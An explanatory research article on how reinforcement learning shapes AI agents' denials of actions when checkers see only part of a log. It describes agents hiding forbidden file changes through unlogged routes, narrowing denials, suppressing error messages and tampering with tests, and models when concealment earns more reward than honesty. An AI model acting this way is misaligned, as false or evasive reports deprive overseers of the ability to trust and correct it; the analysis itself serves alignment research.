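# Reinforcement learning and unobserved actions: what agents learn when the checks on their denials have blind spots

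## Agents that deny an action, and checkers that see only part of what they did

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands or send messages. When it finishes a task, it usually writes a report, in which it often states what it did not do. Developers can train agents to make such statements truthfully by penalising false ones. But they can penalise a false statement only if a checker detects it, and the checker sees only part of what the agent did.

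Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test without changing anything outside the project's repository, the folder that holds the code. Afterwards the user asks whether it touched anything else, and the agent answers, "I changed no files outside the repository." A second program, the checker, compares this answer with a log of the agent's tool calls and sets a reward or a penalty. The log records the path of each file the agent changes with its editing tool. But when the agent runs a program, the log records only that the program ran. That program may have written files outside the repository, wherever its permissions allowed, as ordinary installers often do.

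The agent's answer is an absence claim, a statement that something did not happen or does not exist. If the agent did change a file elsewhere, the answer is a false denial. A false denial need not be deliberate, since the action may have dropped out of the text the agent is working from. The unlogged writes are an observation gap, or blind spot, which is a kind of action or effect that the record does not capture or the checker does not examine.

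### How a verdict becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the trainer lets a model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the outputs in high-scoring attempts become more probable. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, $\tau$ for an attempt and $R$ for the reward. Training pushes up the average reward

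$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)].$$

The designer wants $R$ to depend on the agent's claim and on what happened. The checker has no direct access to what happened, so it computes $R$ from the claim and the record.

A small calculation shows where the difference goes. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each attempt $i$ gets a weight

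$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts. It leaves outside files alone in five and changes an outside file in three, and all eight end with the same denial. The log records the change in only one of the three. If the checker scores a denial 0 when the log contradicts it and 1 otherwise, the mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The attempt that was caught gets a weight of about −2.65, and the other seven get about +0.38 each. Two of those seven end in false denials, which the update strengthens with the same weight as the five true ones.

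If the log had exposed none of the three, all eight scores would have been equal, every weight would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group. *Learning What to Change* (2026) reports a similar case with agents that maintain students' learning records. Before training, the agent's output passed a content check in 169 of 180 trials, but the agent left the stored records in the required state in only 92, and 84 trials had a forbidden side effect. A judge that read only the text would have given nearly all of these trials the same score. A log does not solve this problem if it describes the run inaccurately. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a logged summary can differ from what ran, so a reward based on it can credit work the agent never did.

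### Specification gaming, and a hand in front of a camera

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means earning high reward by satisfying the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted. By April 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples (*Specification gaming*, 2020). In one, the designers of a Lego-stacking task rewarded a robot arm for the height of a red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game kept circling through the same bonus targets instead of finishing the race. Both failures came from a wrong reward formula, so a better view of the scene would not have prevented them.

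In one case from 2017, the failure depended on what the evaluators could see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without a handwritten reward. A person compared short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one, the system fitted a reward function to those choices, and reinforcement learning then maximised the fitted reward. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this particular failure by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

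Evaluators comparing clips of the robot favored those that looked like grasps, so training made such clips more common. OpenAI and Krakovna's group both described this as the robot tricking or fooling its evaluators, but it could happen whether or not the robot's controller represented an evaluator. A false denial that a checker fails to catch can become more common in the same way.

Models have continued to game their tasks as they have improved. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight environments and found that all of them exploited their specifications, Grok 4 the most and the Claude models the least. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate of exploits by between 32% and 170%. *SpecBench* (2026) cites another benchmark in which reinforcement learning after the initial training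 raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. These figures count exploits of a task's scoring, not false denials, but they make it reasonable to ask what the same kind of training does when an agent can exploit a gap in the log used to score it.

### Why an empty log proves little

Let $A$ be everything the agent did and $L$ the part of it that was logged. "I ran the tests" is true if $A$ contains at least one action of a certain kind, so one entry in $L$ is enough to confirm it. "I changed no files outside the repository" is a claim about every action in $A$. One entry in $L$ can refute it, but if there is no such entry, an unlogged action may still have changed a file outside the repository. The claim follows only if we also assume that $L$ contains every relevant action.

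A missing log entry refutes an agent's claim that it took an action only if the log is complete, and the same condition applies when a missing entry is used to confirm a denial. In practice, though, the checker can put the burden of proof on an agent that claims an action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' statements with their session logs, and one of its unsupported cases is "All tests pass" in a session where no test runner ever started. A checker could ask an agent that had run the tests to point to the log entry, but an agent that truthfully says it stayed inside its repository has no entry to point to.

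### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies tools adapted from professional auditing to this problem. A claim about an agent is auditable when whoever makes it has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed to settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Specifying these in advance makes the coding agent's denial more precise. If a program that the agent started wrote to a file, whether "I changed no files" is true depends on whether the claim covers such programs.

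The decision rule has three outcomes. A claim that every action met a policy is contradicted when the required records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported when there is evidence that the record captured every such action and each one complied. In all remaining cases it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Applied to the coding agent, with a file-system monitor standing in for a record that neither the agent nor its operators control, the rule gives these verdicts:

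| Tool-call log | Independent file-system monitor | Verdict on the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Shows an edit outside the repository | Not needed | Contradicted |
| Shows no such edit | Lists every write, none of them outside | Supported |
| Shows no such edit | Lists a write outside by a program the agent started | Contradicted |
| Shows no such edit | Lists a write outside by an unidentified process | Undecidable |
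| Shows no such edit | Does not exist | Undecidable |

Some violations take more than one log entry to establish. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. The violation there is a missing approval, so an email with no matching approval contradicts the claim only if the approval log is complete for the period.

The bottom row of the table follows from a short proof that compares two sessions with identical logs. In one, the agent stays inside the repository. In the other, it takes the same logged actions but also changes an outside file, which the log does not capture. A rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both sessions. "Supported" would be wrong for one and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues add that if any session could gain a violation without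 changing the independent records, a sound rule never returns "supported". The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions from its own records but does not invent any, and that independent writers accurately record what passes through them. The argument applies even if the coding agent has no control over its log, because the log's design already leaves some actions out.

In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily missing evidence can hide real differences between runs by groups of cooperating agents. They used 398 pairs of runs in which human annotators, with the full evidence, had judged one run compliant and the other in violation. In one pair, both runs recorded the same repair to a server's security settings, but a later rollback undid the repair in one of them. The researchers deleted one type of evidence from each pair, such as whether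 a message had arrived or whether a repair had lasted. After the deletion, the two records were identical in 328 pairs (82.4%), compared with 4 before it, and restoring the evidence made 321 of the 328 distinguishable again. The researchers chose to delete evidence they expected to matter, so 82.4% is not an estimate of how often ordinary logs fall short. The experiment does show that a better judge would not solve the problem, because no amount of reasoning over identical records can tell the runs apart. Yu and colleagues also allow a verdict of "undetermined", and they require full observation of the relevant channels before concluding that an agent failed to do something.

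A reward function has to return a number even when an auditor would call a denial "undecidable". The simplest scheme penalises contradicted denials and rewards all others, so an undecidable denial earns the same reward as a supported one. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle whether a denial is true. They constructed their email case for teaching and have not tested the method on a running agent, so the three verdicts are supported by the proof and the long practice of auditing.

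### Complete, intact and detailed records

To support an absence claim, the checker needs evidence that the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues require testing the log against a record that the agent does not write, such as a mail gateway's record of emails or the file-system monitor's record in the coding case. The log is incomplete if an action appears only in the outside record, and an entry that appears only in the log may describe something that never happened.

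Operators often offer a tamper-evident log instead. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit can be detected if someone else holds a copy of a fingerprint to compare. This protects the log's integrity, meaning that the record is as its writer left it, but it doesn't reveal actions that were never logged. In the email case of Zhao and colleagues, a signed and chained log verifies and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. Even with the gateway's record, it's impossible to tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account.

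In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by one coding harness, the software that runs an agent and writes its log. They then made the harness falsify the record, omitting a model reply in 14 runs and adding a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain verified all 28 false records. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) finds the same limit for records of institutional decisions, concluding that no check on such a record alone can determine whether it is true, a property he calls fidelity.

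Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use "fidelity" for a different property, the amount of detail in an entry, and that is the more useful sense for a checker of tool calls. They define two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the record:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{relevant actions with at least one recorded field}}{\text{all relevant actions}}.$$

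Record fidelity is the average, over the actions that did leave a trace, of the share of necessary fields that survive:

$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\text{obs}}(s) \cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F_{\text{obs}}(s)|}.$$

Here $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the set of actions with some trace, $F_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the fields needed to reconstruct what action $s$ did, and $\hat{F}(s)$ the fields that can be recovered from the record. Suppose the coding agent writes twenty files, and reconstructing a write takes four fields (tool, time, path and content). A log that keeps the tool and the time for all twenty has a coverage rate of 1 and a fidelity of 0.5, but it can't be used to answer the user's question because the path is missing. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a policy depends on, compliance with that policy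 is undecidable, however many events the log contains. A check can therefore have blind spots even for actions that were logged. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of this kind on a deployed system, and they give no guidance on how high either measure should be.

### What a penalised agent can do

An agent can often produce the same effect by several routes, each with its own chance of leaving a record. For example, it can change a file with the editing tool or by running a program that writes the file. The coverage that matters for training is the probability that the checker inspects an action taken by a given route. This can be lower than the action coverage rate, because the checker may not read every entry in the log.

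Suppose training penalises every false denial that the checker can contradict. An agent that would otherwise have edited a file outside the repository now has four options. It can refrain, which makes its denial true. It can make the edit and admit it, which breaks the user's instruction but not the rule against false denials. It can make the same change in a way the checker is less likely to see and repeat the denial word for word. Or it can narrow the denial to, say, "I made no edits outside the repository with the editing tool", which is true of everything the checker examines but leaves out what happened elsewhere.

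A developer who penalises false denials hopes the agent will stop taking the action or admit to it. But the checker can't tell restraint from a change of route or a narrower denial, because in each case nothing in the record contradicts what the agent said. The count of contradicted denials would therefore fall whether the agent had become honest or had moved its behaviour to a less checked route (displacement).

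A narrowed denial can also look more accurate than an honest agent's report. In the simulated order-handling task of *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), an agent could raise its score by leaving required orders out of the scope it submitted, and its report was then literally true. An agent that attempted every order and made honest mistakes overstated its accuracy in its report. A monitor that only compared each report's wording with the facts would have flagged the honest agent.

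Which of these responses become more common in training depends on the reward each one earns and on whether it appears in the sampled attempts, because an update can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. If the agent never uses a program to write outside the repository during training, reward cannot reinforce that behaviour.

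## When hiding an action pays more than not doing it

The coding agent's options earn different average rewards, and a short calculation shows when a hidden violation earns the most. The calculation does not assume that the agent plans or compares its options, because a behaviour that scores higher than the alternatives tends to become more common during training once the agent has tried it.

### The reward on each route

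The basic inequality comes from Liu and Xia (2026), in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*. They study two agents that can exchange messages over a public route, which a monitor inspects often, or a shadow route, which it inspects rarely. The same accounting applies to any action that an agent can carry out in more than one way. For route $r$, let $V_r$ be the value of the completed task, $c_r$ the direct cost of using the route, $q_r$ its coverage, $d_r$ the detection rate and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. The average reward is

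$$U_r = V_r - c_r - \lambda q_r d_r.$$

Write $s$ for the shadow route and $p$ for the public one. Subtracting one average from the other shows that the shadow route earns more if

$$\lambda\,(q_p d_p - q_s d_s) > (V_p - V_s) + (c_s - c_p).$$

The left side is the average penalty that the agent avoids by switching to the shadow route. The right side is any loss in task value from switching, plus the extra direct cost. If the checker catches much less on the shadow route, that route can earn more reward despite its higher direct cost and lower task value. Raising $\lambda$ increases the left side, so a heavier penalty on the action also strengthens the incentive to switch routes. Liu and Xia tested the prediction in a game between two small learned agents, and the messages shifted in the predicted direction.

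The share of violations caught is the coverage multiplied by the detection rate. If the checker inspects 10% of the actions on a route and recognises half of the violations among them, it catches 5% of violations. Perfect recognition would raise that only to 10%, because the checker would still not inspect the other 90% of actions.

Equal coverage of all routes removes the agent's reason to switch routes, but it does not necessarily stop the behaviour. If the checker covers both routes equally poorly, the agent uses whichever earns more reward. Liu and Xia's separate condition for suppressing the behaviour is that no route earns more than $U_0$, the best reward available without the action.

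### Adding the agent's report

In Liu and Xia's model the penalty falls on the action. A penalty for false denials falls on an action combined with a statement, so the agent can avoid it by changing either one. The model therefore needs one more quantity, $K$, the reward the agent loses by admitting what it did. Write $p_s$ for the chance that the checker catches a false denial about an action on route $s$, and suppose that the action has the same value $V$ on every route and that the ordinary route is free. A false denial on route $s$ then earns more than either admitting or refraining when

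$$c_s + \lambda p_s < \min(K,\; V - U_0).$$

The left side is the total reward the agent loses by hiding the action, including what it risks losing if caught. This has to be smaller than both the reward it would lose by admitting the action and the reward it would give up by not taking it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the coding agent can fix its failing test with a forbidden shortcut, changing a file outside the repository, which scores 1.0. An honest fix scores 0.6 because it passes only some of the tests. The agent loses 0.5 if it admits the shortcut, and 2 if it falsely denies it and the checker detects the lie. If the agent changes the file by a route that is recorded, the checker catches 90% of false denials. An unrecorded route takes extra steps, which lower the score by 0.1, but the checker then catches 5% of false denials.

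The agent can also use the recorded route and word its denial narrowly. After changing a settings file, for instance, it might report that it changed no source code outside the repository. The log contains the change, but the checker compares the log only with the agent's statement, and it flags the denial as misleading 15% of the time.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
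| Refrains and truthfully denies | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and admits it | 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the recorded route and denies it | 1.0 − 0.9 × 2 | −0.8 |
| Takes the unrecorded route and denies it | 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.05 × 2 | 0.8 |
| Takes the recorded route and narrows the denial | 1.0 − 0.15 × 2 | 0.7 |

The agent earns the most reward by taking the unrecorded route and falsely denying it. It loses 0.2 in total by hiding the action, compared with 0.5 by admitting it and 0.4 by refraining. The penalty works against the behaviour it was designed for, since plainly denying a recorded change is now by far the worst choice. But both remaining ways of concealing the shortcut earn more than honest work.

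The ranking also depends on when the agent chooses. An agent that has already changed the file by the recorded route can no longer get the 0.6 for refraining. It can admit the change for 0.5, deny it for −0.8 or give a narrower denial for 0.7. So an agent can get more reward for misleading than for admitting, even about an action it never meant to hide.

Narrowing is especially effective when the checker uses the report to decide what to inspect. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a model states how much each of several factors influenced its decision and an auditor can check only a few of them. If the auditor concentrates on the factors that the model calls important, a factor that the model leaves out gets no check of this kind. Reporting that factor can then have a negative expected payoff, while leaving it out has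 a payoff of zero. A change to the rule removed this incentive for silence but let the model gain by exaggerating factors that had no influence. The analysis concerns explanations of decisions, but a checker that verifies only the sentences in an agent's report has the same weakness.

### What makes admission costly

If admitting the shortcut doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the best option in the example is to take the shortcut and admit it, for a reward of 1.0. The penalty for a detected false denial is still 2 and the unrecorded route is still available, but a false denial no longer gains the agent anything. A penalty on false denials alone therefore creates no reason to hide. That reason comes from whatever lowers the reward for admission, such as a deduction for breaking the user's instruction or a grader who prefers reports with nothing wrong in them.

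In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a deceptive answer that a lie detector missed, and −1 for a deceptive answer that it caught. The extra point for an undetected lie represents inexpensive human raters who prefer the deceptive answer when they don't know it is deceptive. They state that the detector does not remove the incentive to lie, since an undetected lie is still the best response. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns $2 - 3t$, which is more than the truth earns only when $t$ is below one third. But a kind of lie that the detector always misses earns the full 2, however well the detector catches other lies.

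OpenAI has tried the opposite arrangement. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which the model completes a task and then writes a separate confession, which a judge scores only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its task reward and can also earn the reward for confessing. Barak and colleagues argue that even if a false confession would get past the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge confirms honest confessions more than half the time. They add that an admission is easier to verify than a denial, because the judge has to examine only what the model says it did wrong.

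This argument weakens where the judge has a blind spot. On the unrecorded route in the example, a false denial gets past the checker 95% of the time, so the judge would have to accept an honest confession more than 95% of the time for confessing to earn more reward. That may still be achievable, since an agent that changed a file can say which one. Not penalising admissions also leaves the shortcut as attractive as before, and Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report misbehaviour but do not prevent it.

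A developer who wants both restraint and honesty may get only honesty from a moderate penalty on admitted shortcuts. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, describe a standard result from the economics of law enforcement. An offender who faces a fine $f$ with probability $p$ expects to lose $pf$. If the authority sets the fine for those who report themselves just below $pf$, offenders will report themselves and deterrence hardly changes. In the example, the agent loses 0.2 by hiding the shortcut, so a penalty of 0.19 for admitting it would make the agent admit it. The agent would still take the shortcut, because it would earn 0.81 from an admitted shortcut and only 0.6 from honest work.

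The charge for admitting a shortcut has to exceed 0.4, the difference between 1.0 and 0.6, to deter the agent from taking the shortcut and admitting it. The charge also has to stay below $0.1 + 0.05\lambda$ to keep admission more attractive than the unrecorded route. Both conditions can hold only if the penalty $\lambda$ is above 6. With a penalty of 2, no admission charge makes the agent refrain. It does best to take the shortcut openly if the charge is below 0.2 and to hide it if the charge is above 0.2. With a penalty of 8, a charge of 0.45 produces the order a developer would want, with 0.6 for refraining, 0.55 for admitting and 0.5 for hiding.

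### What a larger penalty can and cannot do

The obvious response is to raise the penalty. In the table below, the agent always earns 0.6 for refraining and 0.5 for admitting the action. The last column gives the share of denials the checker would contradict if the agent always chose the highest-reward option.

| Penalty | Recorded route, denied | Unrecorded route, denied | Narrowed denial | Highest reward | Denials contradicted |
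|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.875 | 0.925 | Narrowed denial | 15% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Unrecorded route | 5% |
| 4 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Unrecorded route | 5% |
| 8 | −6.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Refraining | 0% |

Without any penalty, an agent that always took the recorded route and plainly denied it would be contradicted 90% of the time. Raising the penalty to 2 would cut this rate to 5%, but the agent would still take the shortcut in every attempt. A developer who watched only the contradiction rate would think the penalty had worked very well.

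Once the penalty exceeds 6, the agent does better by refraining than by taking the unrecorded route. That threshold is the net gain from hiding, $1.0 - 0.1 - 0.6 = 0.3$, divided by the 5% chance of detection. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves a general version for insurance contracts that have to make agents report truthfully. The smallest penalty that works is the highest ratio, across kinds of agent, of the gain from misreporting to the probability of detecting it. A moderate gain can therefore require a larger penalty than a large gain if it is much less likely to be detected. If the checker caught only 1% of false denials on the unrecorded route, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 30. If it caught none, the agent would earn 0.9 whatever the penalty, so no penalty would deter it.

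Taking away the proceeds of a detected violation helps a little. In the model of *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an agent that fails an audit receives a penalty and also loses what it would have gained. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 6 to 5 but makes no difference at zero coverage. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* argues that occasional audits can be enough if the auditor also rejects whatever it cannot verify. This works where a compliant agent can supply evidence, but an agent that truthfully denies an action often has none.

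#### When the checker also flags honest denials

Let $f$ now be the share of honest denials that the checker wrongly treats as false. Refraining then earns $0.6 - \lambda f$, and it beats the unrecorded route only when

$$\lambda (0.05 - f) > 0.3.$$

The penalty has to exceed 6 with no false alarms and 15 with a false alarm rate of 3%. At 5% no penalty works, because any increase lowers the honest agent's expected reward as much as that of the agent that hides the action. Polinsky and Shavell give the same analysis for courts and credit it to Png (1986). Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, because both reduce the difference between the punishment the guilty can expect and the punishment the innocent can expect.

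A developer cannot remove a complete blind spot by penalising every denial that the log can neither confirm nor refute. If the log is identical whether or not the agent changed an outside file, any rule based only on the log will penalise honest and false denials at the same rate.

False alarms combined with a large penalty can also make an agent do better by openly breaking the rule than by keeping it. At a false alarm rate of 5% and a penalty of 10, taking the shortcut and admitting it earns 0.5, while refraining and truthfully denying it earns 0.1. Above a penalty of 10, an agent that did honest work would do better to confess to a shortcut it never took than to deny it truthfully.

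#### When the agent can hide more carefully

Now suppose the agent can also take a more laborious route, which subtracts 0.25 from its reward but on which the checker catches only 1% of false denials. At a penalty of 2, the agent earns 0.73 this way, less than on the ordinary unrecorded route. At a penalty of 8, it earns 0.67, more than from any other option, including refraining. Raising the penalty from 2 to 8 would therefore have moved the agent to a better-hidden violation. Refraining would become the best option only once the penalty passed 15.

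Economists have studied this effect in people and firms. Becker argued in 1968 that a state can save money by making fines as large as possible and detection rare. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarises a reply by Malik (1990), who found that the largest fine is no longer the best one when offenders can spend resources on avoiding detection, because a higher fine can increase the incentive to hide. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) applied a similar model to price-fixing cartels and found that a higher fine can lead to higher overcharges. In their model this happens only when a leniency programme is in force, so reducing the penalty for confessing does not automatically solve the problem.

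Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, found that harsher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests but more crimes. Under his assumptions, the largest possible fine is still the most efficient, so these models are not a general argument against severe penalties. They do show that a fall in detected offences is poor evidence of deterrence when offenders can pay to avoid detection.

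#### When the training method rescales the penalty

The threshold of 6 assumes that training follows the average reward. GRPO follows it only loosely, because it rescales the scores within each group. In the original example, a group of eight attempts might contain four that refrain and four that use the unrecorded route and deny it. The checker catches none of the four false denials in 81% of such groups, and each false denial then gets a weight of +1 while each honest attempt gets −1.

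When the checker catches a false denial, that attempt gets a weight of about −2.65. A larger penalty cannot lower the weight further, because it also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Averaged over all such groups, the four false denials together receive a weight of about +3, so the update strengthens hiding even if the penalty is enormous. Without the division, a larger penalty has a larger effect, but a rare detection can still influence the model only if it occurs in the sampled attempts.

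### What the agent has to try first

An agent may never discover which of its options pays most. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that the model never solved at the start. Every attempt earned zero reward, so the updates were also zero, and none of the more elaborate training methods they tried solved this problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, but as *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, very unlikely texts are out of practical reach when the number of samples is limited. Even when a rare behaviour does occur, its probability rises slowly at first. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that under GRPO the expected reinforcement of a possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is proportional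 to its current probability.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a test file that the models could edit, so a model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the file. All eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone had the same incentive to tamper, but only two learned to do it. The other six got better at the puzzle.

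Khalifa and colleagues then took the six models that had not learned to tamper and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, but they stayed in the data because the researchers kept every solution that passed the tests. After further reinforcement learning, two of the models cheated in over 96% of final evaluations. Others cheated in less than 20%, and one stayed near zero.

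The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. One fine-tuned model tampered almost exclusively with the test file, whereas one trained with reinforcement learning alone altered the statement of the puzzle. The two models also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples. False denials can get into training data the same way the cheating solutions did. If a developer filters training reports with a checker that has a blind spot, the false denials it cannot detect stay in the data, and the model learns from them before any penalty applies.

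A model that rarely exploits loopholes at the start of training offers only limited reassurance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and measured when at least half of a model's attempts exploited one. A model that exploited the loophole more often at the start could take longer to reach that point than one that rarely did. The order of the tasks and the learning rate also affected the timing, and sampling more attempts per task made models reach that point sooner. The runs averaged about 59,000 attempts each, so a behaviour with a one in 10,000 chance per attempt would occur about six times in a run, even if training never made it more likely.

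Behaviour missing from a small initial sample can also appear later, as other training changes the model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems that a model failed on all of its first eight attempts. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once, partly because it had made more attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh's model had been earning no reward on its task, and began to earn some after they added easier versions. An agent might similarly progress from small omissions in its reports to larger ones, but neither experiment involved concealment.

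### The pull of the reference model

Many training runs include a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. With $\pi_0$ as the reference model and $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the best attainable model gives each response $y$ a probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula by maximising average reward minus the KL penalty, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one. Responses that are more probable under the reference model stay more probable unless differences in reward outweigh this.

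In the original example, hiding on the unrecorded route earns 0.2 more than refraining. If we ignore the other options and the reference model hides once for every thousand times it refrains, the formula multiplies those odds by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 7, and the trained model hides in 0.7% of cases. It hides in about 5% at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 96% at $\beta = 0.02$. The payoffs stay the same throughout, but hiding becomes more common than refraining once $\beta$ falls below about 0.03. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that have nonzero probability under the reference model.

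A strong KL penalty can therefore keep hiding rare even when hiding earns more reward, and Cundy and Gleave list the penalty as one of the factors that determined whether their models became honest. They also doubt that developers of the largest models can rely on it, because training for reasoning tends to use ever smaller values of $\beta$. The penalty can also fail to prevent hiding if earlier training taught the reference model to leave things out of its reports, because it then keeps the agent close to that behavior.

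## Formal models of training with incomplete observation

The payoff calculation treated detection as a fixed probability. When a person or a model grades an agent's work from a log, the reward also depends on what the grader believes about events that the log doesn't record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) selects for in that case. RLHF trains an agent on an evaluator's comparisons, and it is the method that produced the simulated robot hand in front of the camera.

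### The return as it appears to the evaluator

Let $\tau$ be a complete run, including everything the agent did to the computer, and let $G(\tau)$ be its true return, the total reward the evaluator would give it with full information. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a log. Several runs can produce the same log, so the evaluator has a belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$, the probability that run $\tau'$ lies behind observation $o$. The apparent return of a run is the average under that belief:

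$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator prefers run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\,[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2)]}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the evaluator discriminates. The training system wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw the whole of each run. When it works backwards from the preferences to a return function, it therefore recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, in place of $G$. With unlimited comparisons, the policies that training treats as optimal are those that maximise the average apparent return,

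$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)],$$

and not the average true return $J(\pi)$. The derivation requires deterministic observation, meaning that the same state of the computer always produces the same log entry.

The evaluator's belief can be any probability distribution, but it stays fixed as the agent changes. If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$, because errors about individual runs would cancel out on average. Even in this case, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, GRPO could not favour the better of two runs with identical logs.

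### An installation error that never reaches the log

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward. The agent can then stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and appears in the log either way. A failure subtracts 5, plus a further $r$ if the error was suppressed, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

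If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped or hid a failure. Let $h$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. The silent log then has an apparent return of $1 - h(5 + r)$, while a log with an error message has a return of −4. Suppressing the error looks better when

$$h < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is about 83%. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as an innocent stop would still reward the concealment, because a silent log is only probably bad, while a visible error is certainly bad. The table gives average returns for $r = 1$ when the installation succeeds half the time.

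| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return, $h = 0.5$ | Apparent return, $h = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training selects the suppressed installation, and at 90% it selects the logged one, which really is the best.

More suspicion does not always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Below 83% suspicion, training still selects the suppressed installation. Above 83%, it selects the logged installation, which has a true return of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. Because a silent log would look worse, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail. No level of suspicion makes stopping the best choice, since a suppressed attempt produces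 either the same log as stopping or a visible success. Like the coding agent that truthfully denies changing outside files, the agent that stops has no log entry as evidence.

In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python library. Normal logging records only errors, so a silent log means either that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. If the evaluator is optimistic about silent logs, training selects an agent that skips the installation. If the evaluator is sceptical, training selects one that prints a long success message the evaluator would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long message, training switches from the first agent to the second when the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a silent log means success falls below 30%. Training never selects the quiet installation, even though the evaluator would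 prefer it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator misjudges each run with two quantities, the overestimation error and the underestimation error:

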